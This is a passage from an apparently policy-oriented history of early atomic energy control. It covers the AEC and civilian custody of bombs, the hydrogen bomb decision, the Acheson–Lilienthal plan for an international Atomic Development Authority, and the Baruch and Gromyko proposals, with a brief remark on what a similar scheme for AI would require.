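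Congress did not have to change the law for any of this, because the same clause allowed Truman to refuse the armed forces the bombs in 1948 and Eisenhower to supply them in 1953. The armed forces did not receive the legal authority to use the bombs along with them. During the 1960s the government began to fit some weapons with coded locks, so that the officers holding them could not set them off without a code from higher up.

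### The hydrogen bomb

The commission had still less say over how many bombs the country built and how powerful they became. In May 1949 the Military Liaison Committee sent it new production requirements that would cost at least $230 million in construction. Lilienthal suspected that the officers had based the requirements on what the AEC's plants could produce, but he could not check because he had not seen the war plans.

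McMahon, who had sponsored the Act, now chaired the Joint Committee. According to Hewlett and Duncan, he and his chief aide, William Borden, also believed that the country could never have enough atomic bombs. Congress had created the committee to hold the commission to account, and the committee did so partly by demanding more weapons.

In July Truman asked the Secretaries of State and Defense and the AEC chairman to review the requirements, with access to all relevant information. Lilienthal considered this a victory for civilian control because the armed forces would now have to justify their numbers. Truman still approved the expansion that autumn.

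By then the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb, and American officials were arguing about whether to develop a hydrogen bomb in response. In a hydrogen bomb, an atomic bomb creates the heat and pressure that make light nuclei fuse. The size of the explosion has no obvious upper limit, because designers can keep adding fuel.

The General Advisory Committee met from 28 to 30 October 1949, and all eight members present opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six thought that the United States should never build it. The other two, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join in renouncing it. The members argued that such a large bomb would mainly kill civilians, that atomic bombs could deter or answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and that nobody knew whether the proposed design would work. In the same report, they recommended producing more fissionable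 material and doing more work on battlefield atomic weapons, so they were not arguing for general disarmament.

Three of the five commissioners, Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, also opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean supported the weapon, as did McMahon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the physicist Edward Teller. They argued mainly that Stalin would not hold back just because America did, and that a Soviet monopoly of the bomb would be intolerable. Truman again asked the Secretaries of State and Defense and the AEC chairman for advice, and only Lilienthal had serious objections. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the commission to go ahead.

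The opponents were right about the design. Anders and colleagues recount that calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam showed it would not ignite, and that he and Teller found a workable approach in early 1951. The committee had underestimated how quickly someone might find one. In November 1952 the commission tested a device in the Pacific with a yield of 10.4 megatons, more than 500 times that of the first atomic test.

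It is harder to judge whether American restraint would have changed Soviet plans. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen such restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. That is good evidence against Fermi and Rabi's proposal, although Stalin did not confide in Sakharov and no one made the offer.

Few people took part in the decision. The public first heard of the debate in November 1949, when Senator Edwin Johnson, the co-sponsor of the May–Johnson bill, let it slip on television.

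The Act let the scientific advisers and the commissioners state their views but gave them no veto, even when majorities of both bodies agreed. The commission also lost a later, smaller dispute. It rejected Teller's request for a second weapons laboratory, so he took his campaign to the Joint Committee and the Department of Defense. By March 1952 he had enough allies that the commission gave in, and the laboratory opened in Livermore, California, that September.

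Civilian control kept nearly all the bombs out of military hands until 1953 and established that an elected official would decide on their use. It did very little to limit the arsenal, which grew from about 300 weapons in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960. A civilian agency supplied all of them, on the orders of civilian Presidents and with money from Congress. Once the Cold War had begun, many civilians wanted as many weapons as soldiers did, although supporters of the McMahon bill had tended to assume they would want fewer.

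### What secrecy cost

Britain and Canada were the first foreign countries to suffer from the Act's secrecy rules. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill had promised to share work on the bomb and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. In November 1945, Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers agreed to continue co-operating. Section 10 nevertheless prohibited exchanging information on industrial uses with other nations until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and the Restricted Data rules covered information about weapons.

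American officials disagreed about what their government had promised Britain. At a White House meeting in April 1947, Secretary of War Robert Patterson said that most of the Quebec Agreement was still in force. Truman was sure that it had ended with the war. Forrestal, then Secretary of the Navy, thought that American loans had cancelled any debt to the British. Hewlett and Duncan also report that nobody had told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about the agreement to exchange information. This secrecy made the break with Britain more likely, because Congress cut off an ally without knowing what the President had promised it.

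Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. A year later the United States, Britain and Canada arranged a limited exchange of information. In return, Britain gave up its right to be consulted before America used the bomb and gave the Americans more of the uranium from the Belgian Congo. Talks about a fuller partnership broke down in early 1950, when the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed that he had passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the British and American projects. Britain still tested its bomb in October 1952. In 1958 Congress changed the law so that the two countries could share weapons information again. Canada, which had also lost access, built reactors but no bombs.

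The cut-off probably slowed the British by making them repeat work that some of their own scientists had helped to do. It could not prevent the most important leak, because Fuchs had given away the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, before the Act existed.

Congress kept the Restricted Data category in the later version of the Act, and the most famous court case over it came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. He said he had pieced it together from public sources, interviews and authorised visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the information was still Restricted Data, no matter who had assembled it, and sued to stop publication. The 1946 Act had let the commission ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happened.

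In March, Judge Robert Warren blocked the article. American courts almost never stop publication in advance, but he reasoned that wrongly allowing the article might contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would only restrict the press for a time. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

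No higher court decided whether the government can constitutionally treat a private citizen's own work as secret from birth. But the case showed that the rule was weak in practice, because the government could stop one magazine for six months but could not, by 1979, stop everyone who was able to work the idea out. Secrecy had protected the bomb fairly well while the knowledge was new and few people had it. It hardly protected uranium plants and plutonium reactors, since their owners had to guard those physically.

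### The reforms of 1954 and 1974

Even Truman had not meant the state monopoly to be permanent. In July 1948 he said he hoped to give private industry a larger part once people understood the technology better and had found ways to reduce its hazards. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (U.S. Congress, 1954) kept the commission and both its advisory and military committees, but allowed companies to get licences to own and run power reactors. Until 1964, the government still owned the fissionable material that fuelled them. The act also made it easier to share information on peaceful uses with allies, but did not substantially change the section on manufacturing and holding weapons.

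The commission now had to help a young industry grow and also decide whether each reactor was safe enough to run. These jobs conflicted, because strict safety rules made power stations slower and more expensive to build. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of the commission's own experts questioned whether the emergency cooling systems it had approved would work.

In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and divided its work between a regulator and a research agency, according to EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established*. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected civilian reactors. Its regulations are still based on the 1954 Act, with several major amendments, according to National Academies Press' *The McMahon Act*. The research agency took over the weapons plants and laboratories, and in 1977 it became part of the new Department of Energy, a civilian department that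 still makes America's nuclear weapons.

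## The Acheson–Lilienthal plan for international ownership

In early 1946, while senators were still arguing over which Americans should run the atomic plants, a small group working for the State Department concluded that no country should own such plants. The group proposed an international Atomic Development Authority (ADA) that would control the world's uranium and own every plant able to turn it into bomb material, including Oak Ridge and Hanford.

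### The committee and its consultants

Secretary of State Byrnes set up a committee on 7 January to study what safeguards the United States would need in the coming UN talks. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired it, and the other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former War Department official. At their first meeting they decided they could not discuss safeguards without a plan, and that other countries would expect the Americans to provide one. They wanted people who could spend most of their time on the plan, so on 23 January they appointed a board of five consultants.

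David Lilienthal, who later chaired the AEC, led the board. He was then running the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that built dams and sold electricity. Three members came from industry: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto, and Harry Winne of General Electric. The fifth member was Oppenheimer. Zaidi and Dafoe describe him as the group's leader, which isn't far wrong, although the title page gives that position to Lilienthal. The consultants began by studying nuclear physics, and the others depended heavily on Oppenheimer, the only physicist among them, to know what was possible.

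The five visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and worked almost without a break for more than seven weeks. They disagreed widely at first and expected only to list options with their strengths and weaknesses. But they unanimously recommended a single plan, which they called "a place to begin", in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). The State Department published the report on 28 March as a basis for public discussion, without adopting it as policy. It soon became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

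### Why inspectors could not police a ban

The consultants started from the idea favoured by most people who had thought seriously about controlling the bomb, but rejected it. Under that idea, governments would outlaw the bomb, keep their own atomic industries and admit inspectors. The consultants rejected it because most of the steps towards an atomic power station are also steps towards a bomb. If a country may lawfully run a reactor that makes plutonium, it has the material for bombs and has only promised not to make them.

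Inspectors would therefore have to watch every stage from the mine onwards. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, a factory that separates uranium-235, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as gauges, and keep track of where scientists, probably including students, worked. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

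The Acheson–Lilienthal report also doubted that good scientists would want to work for a body that did nothing but look for cheating. Such a body might attract the kind of men who had joined the squads enforcing Prohibition. These inspectors would soon fall behind the people they were watching, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

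Barnard and colleagues gave even more weight to the effect on relations between governments. If two rival countries ran plutonium reactors, each would suspect the other of secretly making bombs, which would give each a reason to start making them first. Inspectors would make this worse, because their daily work would be to question whether a government was telling the truth.

This is a strong argument against relying on inspection alone, and the consultants claimed no more than that. They still called inspection a vital part of any system, and they wanted to know what else governments would have to do to make the inspectors' job small enough to manage.

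### Uranium and the Authority's powers

The plan depended on the fact that uranium was the only material found in useful quantities that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, which was somewhat more common, could also yield an atomic explosive, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process. Geologists believed that rich deposits of both metals occurred only under special conditions, so a controlling body would have a limited area to search. Control would have been far harder if engineers could have extracted atomic energy from clay, as one high official had reportedly predicted.

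The consultants thought people might never reproduce on earth the fusion that powers the sun. The hydrogen bomb soon proved them wrong, but their argument largely held because the bomb's atomic trigger still depends on uranium.

The ADA would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, do all the mining and refining, and keep the stocks. It would build and run the separation plants and the plutonium reactors. It would also carry out research, including on atomic explosives, because the consultants reasoned that someone would discover new ways to make bombs and that the ADA had to learn of them first to recognise them elsewhere.

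They expected these duties to make the ADA better at policing too. Scientists might join an organisation that developed power stations and new medical treatments, much as able young people had joined the airlines. The ADA would design its own plants, so it could choose a process that was easy to audit. It could also refuse to mine a deposit where ore could easily go missing. Its engineers would visit nationally owned reactors to give advice, and would notice anything wrong.

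This last hope was probably too optimistic. Wu (1972) pointed out in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which later took on much of this work, were professional inspectors rather than researchers who policed atomic energy as a sideline.

The ADA would recruit its staff internationally under a charter ratified by its member countries. A UN body, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee its work roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies. The consultants left the details, including how much to pay countries for their uranium, to whoever wrote the charter.

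### A hidden mine under each system

The case for international ownership rests mainly on what happens when someone breaks the rules. Suppose a country secretly opens a uranium mine in a remote valley and a foreign geologist comes across it.

Under a ban policed by inspectors, a country could have several lawful uranium mines supplying its power stations. If an unregistered mine were discovered, the government could say that it was also meant to supply them and that a clerk forgot to register it. The mine alone wouldn't disprove this. Inspectors would have to trace the ore to a refinery and then to a reactor, and account for all the plutonium, while the government disputed each request for access. Other governments that wanted to avoid a crisis could choose to believe the explanation.

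Under the Atomic Development Authority (ADA), no country could lawfully run its own uranium mine, so a geologist who discovered one would have found a violation, whatever the government meant to do with the ore. Barnard and colleagues called the opening of such a mine a "red light" in itself, and they applied the same rule to a secret reactor or separation plant. Because mining is the first step toward a bomb, other countries would be warned while the violator was still years from having one.

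The mine should also be easier to find. The country has no lawful uranium industry in which to hide the lorries, the refinery and the skilled workers, and the ADA could use its own survey to choose which valleys to watch. But a mine that nobody finds is just as useful to a cheat under either system.

The consultants replied that a country needs a series of large and unusual installations as well as a mine, and they thought it could not conceal the total effort. If investigators had an even chance of finding each of four installations, for example the mine, the refinery, the reactor and the plutonium extraction plant, the country would have only one chance in sixteen of hiding them all. This calculation assumes that the four chances are independent, but a police state that closed a whole region to foreigners might hide four installations almost as easily as one.

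The ADA's right of access was therefore extremely important, but it was one of the less developed parts of the plan. Geologists could enter a country to survey it, and engineers could visit reactors that used the ADA's material. If the ADA suspected a site where it had neither right, it might take its evidence to the International Court of Justice, which could ask the government to let investigators in. The consultants didn't say what should happen if the government refused. They admitted that the court procedure raised many questions and offered it only as an idea worth exploring.

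Two members of Acheson's committee, Conant and Groves, saw this weakness. According to Wu, they thought the consultants had played down the need for inspection too much. Lilienthal agreed to make changes, but the final text still gave inspection little support. McCloy wondered whether the plan might help to open up Soviet society. Acheson discouraged the idea because he did not think an agreement on atomic energy could settle the basic disputes between the United States and the Soviet Union.

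Fred Searls, a mining engineer on Bernard Baruch's staff, doubted that one body could manage all the sources of uranium. Some mines produced uranium as a by-product of other minerals that mattered to a country's economy, and John Hancock, another adviser, expected such countries to refuse international ownership. These objections helped persuade Baruch to soften the plan for the mines.

Prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946. These discoveries weakened the consultants' hope that the ADA's geologists would need less access over time as they ruled out one area after another. The ADA would have had to search more, but an unauthorised mine would have been just as clear a violation wherever it was.

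### Safe and dangerous activities

The consultants tried to leave countries and companies as much of the atomic field as they safely could. They thought a complete ADA monopoly would be hard to live under, would bring back some of the irritation and deceit they expected from mass inspection, and would disrupt American industry.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough fissionable material of the right quality, or turning that material into a weapon. A plant also counted as dangerous if minor changes would let it do one of these things. The report classified activities as dangerous or not dangerous as follows.

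| Activity | Who could do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The ADA | It provides the raw material for bombs. |
| Enriching uranium-235 | The ADA | It produces bomb material. |
| Running plutonium reactors and the plants that extract the plutonium | The ADA | They produce bomb material, along with large amounts of power. |
| Research on atomic explosives | The ADA | It shows how to turn the material into a weapon. |
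| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Anyone | It does nothing to help make a bomb. |
| Running small research reactors | Countries, with a licence | They hold and produce too little material. |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Countries, with a licence and some supervision | The fuel would need long and conspicuous treatment before anyone could use it in a bomb. |

The consultants said that the line was not perfectly sharp and would move. The ADA would have to keep reviewing it and might have to take back an activity it had earlier left to countries. They recognised that this would be difficult but did not say how the ADA would do it. A government that had spent heavily on power stations would be reluctant to give them up after a new discovery in physics.

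The safe activities also depended on the dangerous ones. The ADA's plants had to make the fuel for the licensed power reactors, and in the process would generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt those reactors produced. So even if everything went well, the ADA would produce about half of the world's atomic power. The licensed reactors also could not start for several years, until the ADA had built up enough fuel.

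### What denaturing could do

The power reactors in the last row of the table mattered most to countries that wanted their own atomic energy, and they were acceptable only because of denaturing. The ADA would mix uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope that made it unsuitable for bombs but still usable in a reactor. Chemists could not remove the added isotope, so to make bombs from the fuel a country would need a separation plant like the one at Oak Ridge, though smaller.

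The consultants wrote that denatured material did not "readily" lend itself to bombs, that a skilled country could reverse the denaturing, and that future inventions might make the material explosive even without reversing it. They estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

The public thought denaturing came closer to solving the problem than it did, and people outside the project could not check because the technical details were secret. Groves convened twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, and on 9 April the State Department (1946) released their statement to clear up the misunderstanding.

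The State Department release said that denaturing alone could not make a system of control safe. A country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had a hidden plant. The release also said that denaturing would not always prevent an explosion, and in some cases would only make the bomb much weaker. It still described denaturing as probably helpful within the larger plan.

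Even this modest hope was only partly justified. In June Baruch told UNAEC that the public had overestimated denaturing, and UNAEC's reports allowed countries to use denatured material only if the process proved to work. Wu wrote in 1972 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in practice. Denaturing works reasonably well for uranium-235, which operators can dilute with uranium-238, and most of today's power reactors run on a mixture too weak for a bomb. Plutonium was the greater problem because nobody found a comparably practical way to spoil it for weapons.

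### Plants in several countries

The Atomic Development Authority (ADA) would have no army able to defend its plants. The consultants thought UN guards might be worth having, but only as a token, because the country around a plant could always overpower them. They relied instead on spreading similar plants and stocks across several countries. A government that seized those on its own soil would then gain little, because its rivals could seize the ones on theirs.

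The Acheson–Lilienthal report openly explained why the dangerous plants should be spread among countries. With every large plant in the United States, a country that feared the Americans could only trust their peaceful intentions or start a secret programme of its own. It would feel safer once some of the plants were within its borders. The charter would therefore set the balance of plants between countries, and each country could then choose the sites within its territory and use the power.

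*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that after seizing ADA plants, a country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. To preserve that interval, the ADA would keep its stocks small, denature or dilute them where it could, and design its plants to be hard to convert. If a government expelled the ADA's staff from a plutonium plant, other countries would know at once and have about a year to use diplomacy, prepare their defences or take over the plants on their own soil.

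If the plan broke down, an arms race might well follow, but it would begin in public and from a fairly even start, which would be much better than a surprise attack. But the plan would also give dangerous plants to countries that had none, putting several governments within a year or so of a bomb. The start would not be completely even either, because the Americans would still have the people who had already built bombs.

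The estimate of a year was also rather fragile. The scientists' statement of April allowed only some months for a country with a working separation plant, and a government that seized one of the ADA's separation plants would have one. The consultants were thinking of a war that would take many bombs to decide. Once hydrogen bombs existed, a country could do enormous damage with a handful of them, so it would need less time to become a threat.

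### The existing bombs and the handover

Once the plan was fully in force, no country would legally own atomic bombs, fissionable material or the plants that made it. The plan did not specify when the United States would reach that point. Acheson's committee wrote in its covering letter that the United States need not stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the ADA opened. It would have to stop at some stage, but the American government would choose which one.

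The consultants were equally vague about the bombs that already existed. They listed them among the things that, on a negotiated schedule, the United States would have to give up. They wrote that some of these would cease and others would pass to the ADA, but did not say which applied to the bombs. This mattered because an ADA that inherited the bombs would itself have been a military power.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report specified the order in which the Atomic Development Authority (ADA) would take control. The ADA could do little until it knew where the uranium was and controlled it, so its geologists would start work before it took over any American plant. It would take over factories next and explosives last. The United States would release its secrets in a similar order, beginning with enough theory for the UN delegates to understand the proposal and ending with how to build the bomb.

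Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a well-equipped country that could build a bomb within five years. It seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could build one that fast. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after the committee wrote this.

The consultants assured American readers that the United States would remain in a "favorable position" if the plan collapsed during the transition, because the plants would still be on American soil. The same passage would have worried a Soviet reader, whose government would have to admit foreign geologists and give up its uranium without knowing how long the Americans would keep their factories and bombs.

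Barnard and colleagues regarded the timetable as a matter for negotiators. They argued that it might determine whether other countries accepted the plan but would not affect how well the ADA worked once it was running. That was true of the ADA as an organisation, but the timetable also determined how long the Soviet Union would have to trust the United States, and Barnard and colleagues had themselves rejected a simple ban because it depended too much on trust.

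### The plan without denaturing

If denaturing failed, the licensed power reactors would be dangerous by the consultants' test. The ADA would then have to either own them too, which would come close to the complete monopoly the consultants wanted to avoid, or let countries keep them and send in many more inspectors. The warning time after a seizure would also shrink, because the stocks would be closer to being usable in bombs. Countries that wanted their own atomic power industry would have less reason to join.

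The case for owning the mines, the separation plants and the plutonium reactors does not depend on denaturing. Without it, finding a secret mine would still be enough to establish a violation, and the ADA would still know more about uranium than any single country. The plants could still balance one another if the ADA spread them out. Tracers would remain safe, as would research reactors with too little material for a bomb. The case does depend on there being an activity that every bomb-maker has to carry out, that outsiders can recognise, and that countries can leave to someone else. Uranium mining met those conditions well in 1946, and a similar plan for AI would need an equivalent activity.

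## The Baruch Plan and the Soviet counterproposal

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report explained how the Atomic Development Authority would detect a secret uranium mine, but not how other countries should respond to the government that opened it. It also left open when the United States would give up its bombs. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission took up both questions, and Bernard Baruch's proposal for dealing with violators became the main public dispute of 1946.

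### From Moscow to the UNAEC

In November 1945, Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers proposed a UN commission on atomic energy. Byrnes took the proposal to a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow the next month. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets put it last on a long agenda, then surprised Byrnes by accepting it with only one change. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, would still create the commission, but the commission would answer to the Security Council on matters affecting security.

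The change mattered because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could block an important decision by voting against it. Most members of the Assembly were closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union, so Soviet diplomats had moved the last step of the process to a body where the other members could not outvote them.

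The Assembly created the UNAEC on 24 January 1946, made up of the eleven members of the Security Council plus Canada. In its resolution, the Assembly asked for proposals on four subjects: exchanging basic scientific information, limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals, and using inspection and other safeguards to protect countries that complied. The work was to proceed in stages, each of which had to succeed before the next began. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the earlier American draft for Moscow would have let one stage start before the previous one was complete. Both sides later found support in the resolution, Gromyko in its call to eliminate weapons and the Americans in its safeguards and stages.

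### Truman's choice of negotiator

On 17 March, the day Acheson's committee sent its report to Byrnes, Truman asked Baruch to represent the United States. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War. He had no background in physics but many friends in the Senate, which would have to approve any treaty by a two-thirds majority. Senators had just learned of the Canadian spy case, and some feared that the State Department would give the bomb away. They were more likely to trust Baruch than Oppenheimer or Lilienthal. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that the appointment made him feel sick.

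Baruch wanted to draft his own proposal and feared that the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which was already public, would limit what he could propose. After a long argument with the State Department, he accepted most of the report but insisted on adding penalties. Truman backed him, saying when they met on 7 June that there would have been no world war if other countries had supported Stimson, then Secretary of State, in opposing Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931.

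### What Baruch changed

Baruch presented the American plan in New York on 14 June, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He kept the Atomic Development Authority and most of its duties from the consultants' plan, but changed other parts of it.

| Issue | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mines | The ADA owns or leases all useful deposits and does all the mining. | The ADA has "dominion" over uranium and thorium, but the form of control depends on the deposit. |
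| Plants that make bomb material | The ADA owns and runs them. | The ADA manages them completely and owns what they produce. |
| Penalties | The report proposes none. | Countries fix severe penalties in the treaty. |
| Veto | The report does not mention it. | No country can use it to protect a violator. |
| Disclosure | The United States releases theory first and bomb design last. | The order is similar, but after the first explanations nothing more follows until countries ratify the treaty. |
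| American bombs | The United States stops making them at a stage it chooses. The report is vague about existing bombs. | The United States stops making them, and disposes of existing ones under the treaty, once control is working and penalties are in place. |

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Baruch shifted mining and refining to private industry, but his speech was less definite. He called tight control of raw materials a keystone of the plan and left the details to depend on geology and economics. Even so, he gave up an important way to detect violations. If some countries could lawfully run their own mines, an unregistered mine would no longer prove a violation by itself.

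Baruch changed the Acheson–Lilienthal report's approach to disclosure less than his critics suggested. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the opening survey of uranium as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Soviet Union would reveal its resources while the United States gave up little and could still withdraw. But the consultants had also wanted the ADA's geologists to start work before the ADA took over any American plant. According to State Department records, Baruch said at a meeting in August that the idea of stages was deeply embedded in the report, and that Senators Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg had been most emphatic about it.

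Baruch's terms for the American bombs were clearer than the consultants', but not much more reassuring to a Soviet reader. The United States would stop making bombs only when an "adequate" control system was in effective operation, and Baruch gave no date for that. He also made the offer subject to American constitutional processes, so the Senate would have to agree.

### The case for punishment without a veto

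Baruch listed five offences: possessing or using a bomb illegally, possessing or separating bomb material illegally, seizing the ADA's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. He left the negotiators to choose the penalties, but wanted them as immediate and certain as possible. He also suggested that the UN could punish individuals, under the principles the Allies were then applying to German leaders at Nuremberg.

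His main argument was about how quickly a violation could produce a bomb. A country that seized one of the ADA's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. If Soviet troops expelled the ADA's staff from a plutonium plant on Soviet soil, the Soviet delegate would veto any sanction in the Security Council, and under the Charter the Council could then do nothing. If the Americans asked a smaller country to join a blockade, it could reply that the UN had not authorised one. Governments might spend much of those twelve months arguing over whether they had the right to act.

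Baruch's treaty would have committed its signatories to the penalty in advance. After a seizure, they would only have to establish that it had happened, and the Soviet government would know this before it sent troops.

The veto also made the penalties unequal. The five countries that held it included those most able to build bombs, so under a treaty that kept the veto, the Security Council could punish Mexico or Egypt but not the Soviet Union or the United States. Baruch was offering to give up the American veto too, although the United States gave up little by doing so while it could count on a majority.

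Baruch thought that no country would give up a winning weapon for a promise, because earlier treaties that only renounced war or weapons had failed. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, later supported him by listing failed bans, including bans on poisoning wells and on explosive projectiles, according to *Soviet's Proposal* (Papers Past). Baruch said he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy. He told the delegates, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

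The speech did not explain who would carry out the punishment. The UN had no forces of its own, so in practice the enforcers would have been the United States and any countries that joined it.

### The Gromyko plan

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June. Britain, Canada, China, Brazil and Mexico supported the American approach at the same meeting, although Canada's delegate suggested leaving procedure until members had agreed on more basic matters (Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reporting to its government).

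Gromyko started from the bomb itself, arguing that its secret could not stay with one country indefinitely and that distrust would grow as long as anyone kept making such weapons. His proposal, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), would have required its parties never to use atomic weapons, to stop making and storing them, and to destroy all existing bombs within three months of the convention taking effect.

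The convention would class violations as crimes against humanity, and each country would have six months to pass a law punishing them severely. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, any country could sign, whether or not it belonged to the UN. The convention would come into force after the Security Council approved it and enough countries ratified it.

Gromyko also wanted to keep the veto and have the UNAEC set up two committees. One would organise the exchange of information, including industrial methods and the location of raw materials. The other would study how to prevent harmful uses and would consider inspection, control and sanctions.

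Gromyko gave his fullest defence of this order in February 1947, in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He said that a full system of control would take a long time to design even if all went well, while countries could agree on a ban at once and keep working on control afterwards. He called atomic bombs weapons of aggression because they were mainly useful against large cities, and argued that countries should be able to outlaw them as they had outlawed poison gas and germ warfare. He also thought that the Americans were using continued production to pressure others into accepting their plan.

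That last complaint had some force, since the United States was adding to its stockpile while it asked others to accept inspection. Gromyko's comparison with gas was weaker, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its manufacture, and governments went on making it. Soldiers in Europe largely refrained from using gas in the Second World War, but both sides had stocks with which to retaliate. Gromyko's convention would have removed the known atomic bombs without giving anyone a way to find hidden ones.

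The Soviet proposal would also have placed unequal burdens on the two countries. Only the United States had bombs to destroy. The Soviet Union would have had to abandon a secret programme, and nobody outside the country could have checked that it did. The enforcement clause made this worse, because Soviet officials who built a bomb on Stalin's orders would have been tried in Stalin's courts. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946), Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and said he thought it was meant to win the moral lead and hide the basic issue of inspection.

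At the end of July, Gromyko denied that he wanted to rely on national action alone. According to the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946), he told a private committee meeting that the Security Council could impose international sanctions on violators. But the Soviet Union could veto any sanction against itself. He also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, because only co-operation between countries could guarantee that they kept an agreement.

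### A majority that Moscow could not trust

The Soviet objection to the Atomic Development Authority (ADA) was better than the Soviet plan. In March 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that the controlling body would have a majority that "may make one-sided decisions", and that the Soviet people could not count on that majority's goodwill (Wanganui Chronicle, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, 1947). His government would not let such a body decide the fate of its economy or inspect whatever it liked.

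The ADA would have owned power stations as well as bomb material. Its managers could have decided which countries got new reactors and how much fuel went to the licensed ones. If a Soviet industrial region came to depend on an ADA power plant, a board with a Western majority could delay an extension or withhold fuel on safety grounds, and the Soviet government could appeal only to other countries that usually voted with the United States. The board might never do this, but a government planning its economy decades ahead could reasonably refuse to take the risk.

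The Soviet Union had reason to fear being permanently outvoted. Of the UNAEC's twelve members, only Poland regularly sided with it. Baruch's defence of majority decisions therefore seemed fair to governments that expected to be in the majority, while the Soviet Union took it as a demand to submit.

### Whether the veto mattered

Some prominent Americans thought Baruch was wrong to make an issue of the Security Council veto. Acheson, the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all held that if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries would decide for themselves what to do. Wallace argued in a July letter to Truman, which became public in September, that the other signatories could then even declare war, and that a Soviet vote in the Security Council could not stop them.

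Acheson also objected on diplomatic grounds. He thought the talk of swift and sure punishment added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly make the Soviet Union reject it. The consultants had deliberately avoided the subject because, according to the Department of Energy, they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

Baruch replied that leaving the subject out would be a deception, because everyone's security depended on it. He wanted the treaty to settle in advance that a violator could not use the law to protect itself. By December he was saying that only countries that meant to cheat could want a veto, a remark Gromyko called "light-minded".

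The critics were right about the most feared case, a Soviet seizure of a plutonium plant. The only serious punishment would have been war or the threat of it, and American leaders would have made that decision whatever the UN Charter allowed. Zaidi and Dafoe largely agree, writing that the veto probably had no strategic value.

Baruch's clause would have been more useful against a smaller country allied with a veto-holding power. If a Soviet ally had built a secret reactor, the Soviet Union could have vetoed a trade embargo. Without the veto, the Council could have imposed one, and neutral countries would have been legally required to comply. This benefit was real but modest compared with the risk of losing the Soviet Union's agreement altogether.

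The Americans could also have relied on the right of self-defence. The UN Charter allows countries to defend themselves against an armed attack without waiting for the Security Council to vote. In July Baruch's delegation suggested that the treaty could define an armed attack to include some of the steps towards using an atomic bomb, and the UNAEC's first report, adopted that December, recognised that a grave violation might trigger the right of self-defence. This approach would have given other countries much of the legal basis Baruch wanted for acting against a violator, without changing the veto. The American delegation nevertheless kept both demands.

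Gromyko's case for the veto was inconsistent. He agreed that the Security Council had to punish violators, and told it in February 1947 that only naive people could believe the veto might prevent punishment, although a permanent member could plainly use the veto to protect itself. His more serious argument was that the great powers had accepted the veto as the basis of the UN less than two years earlier, and that Baruch was asking one of them to accept in advance that it might be the criminal.

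### From Bikini to December

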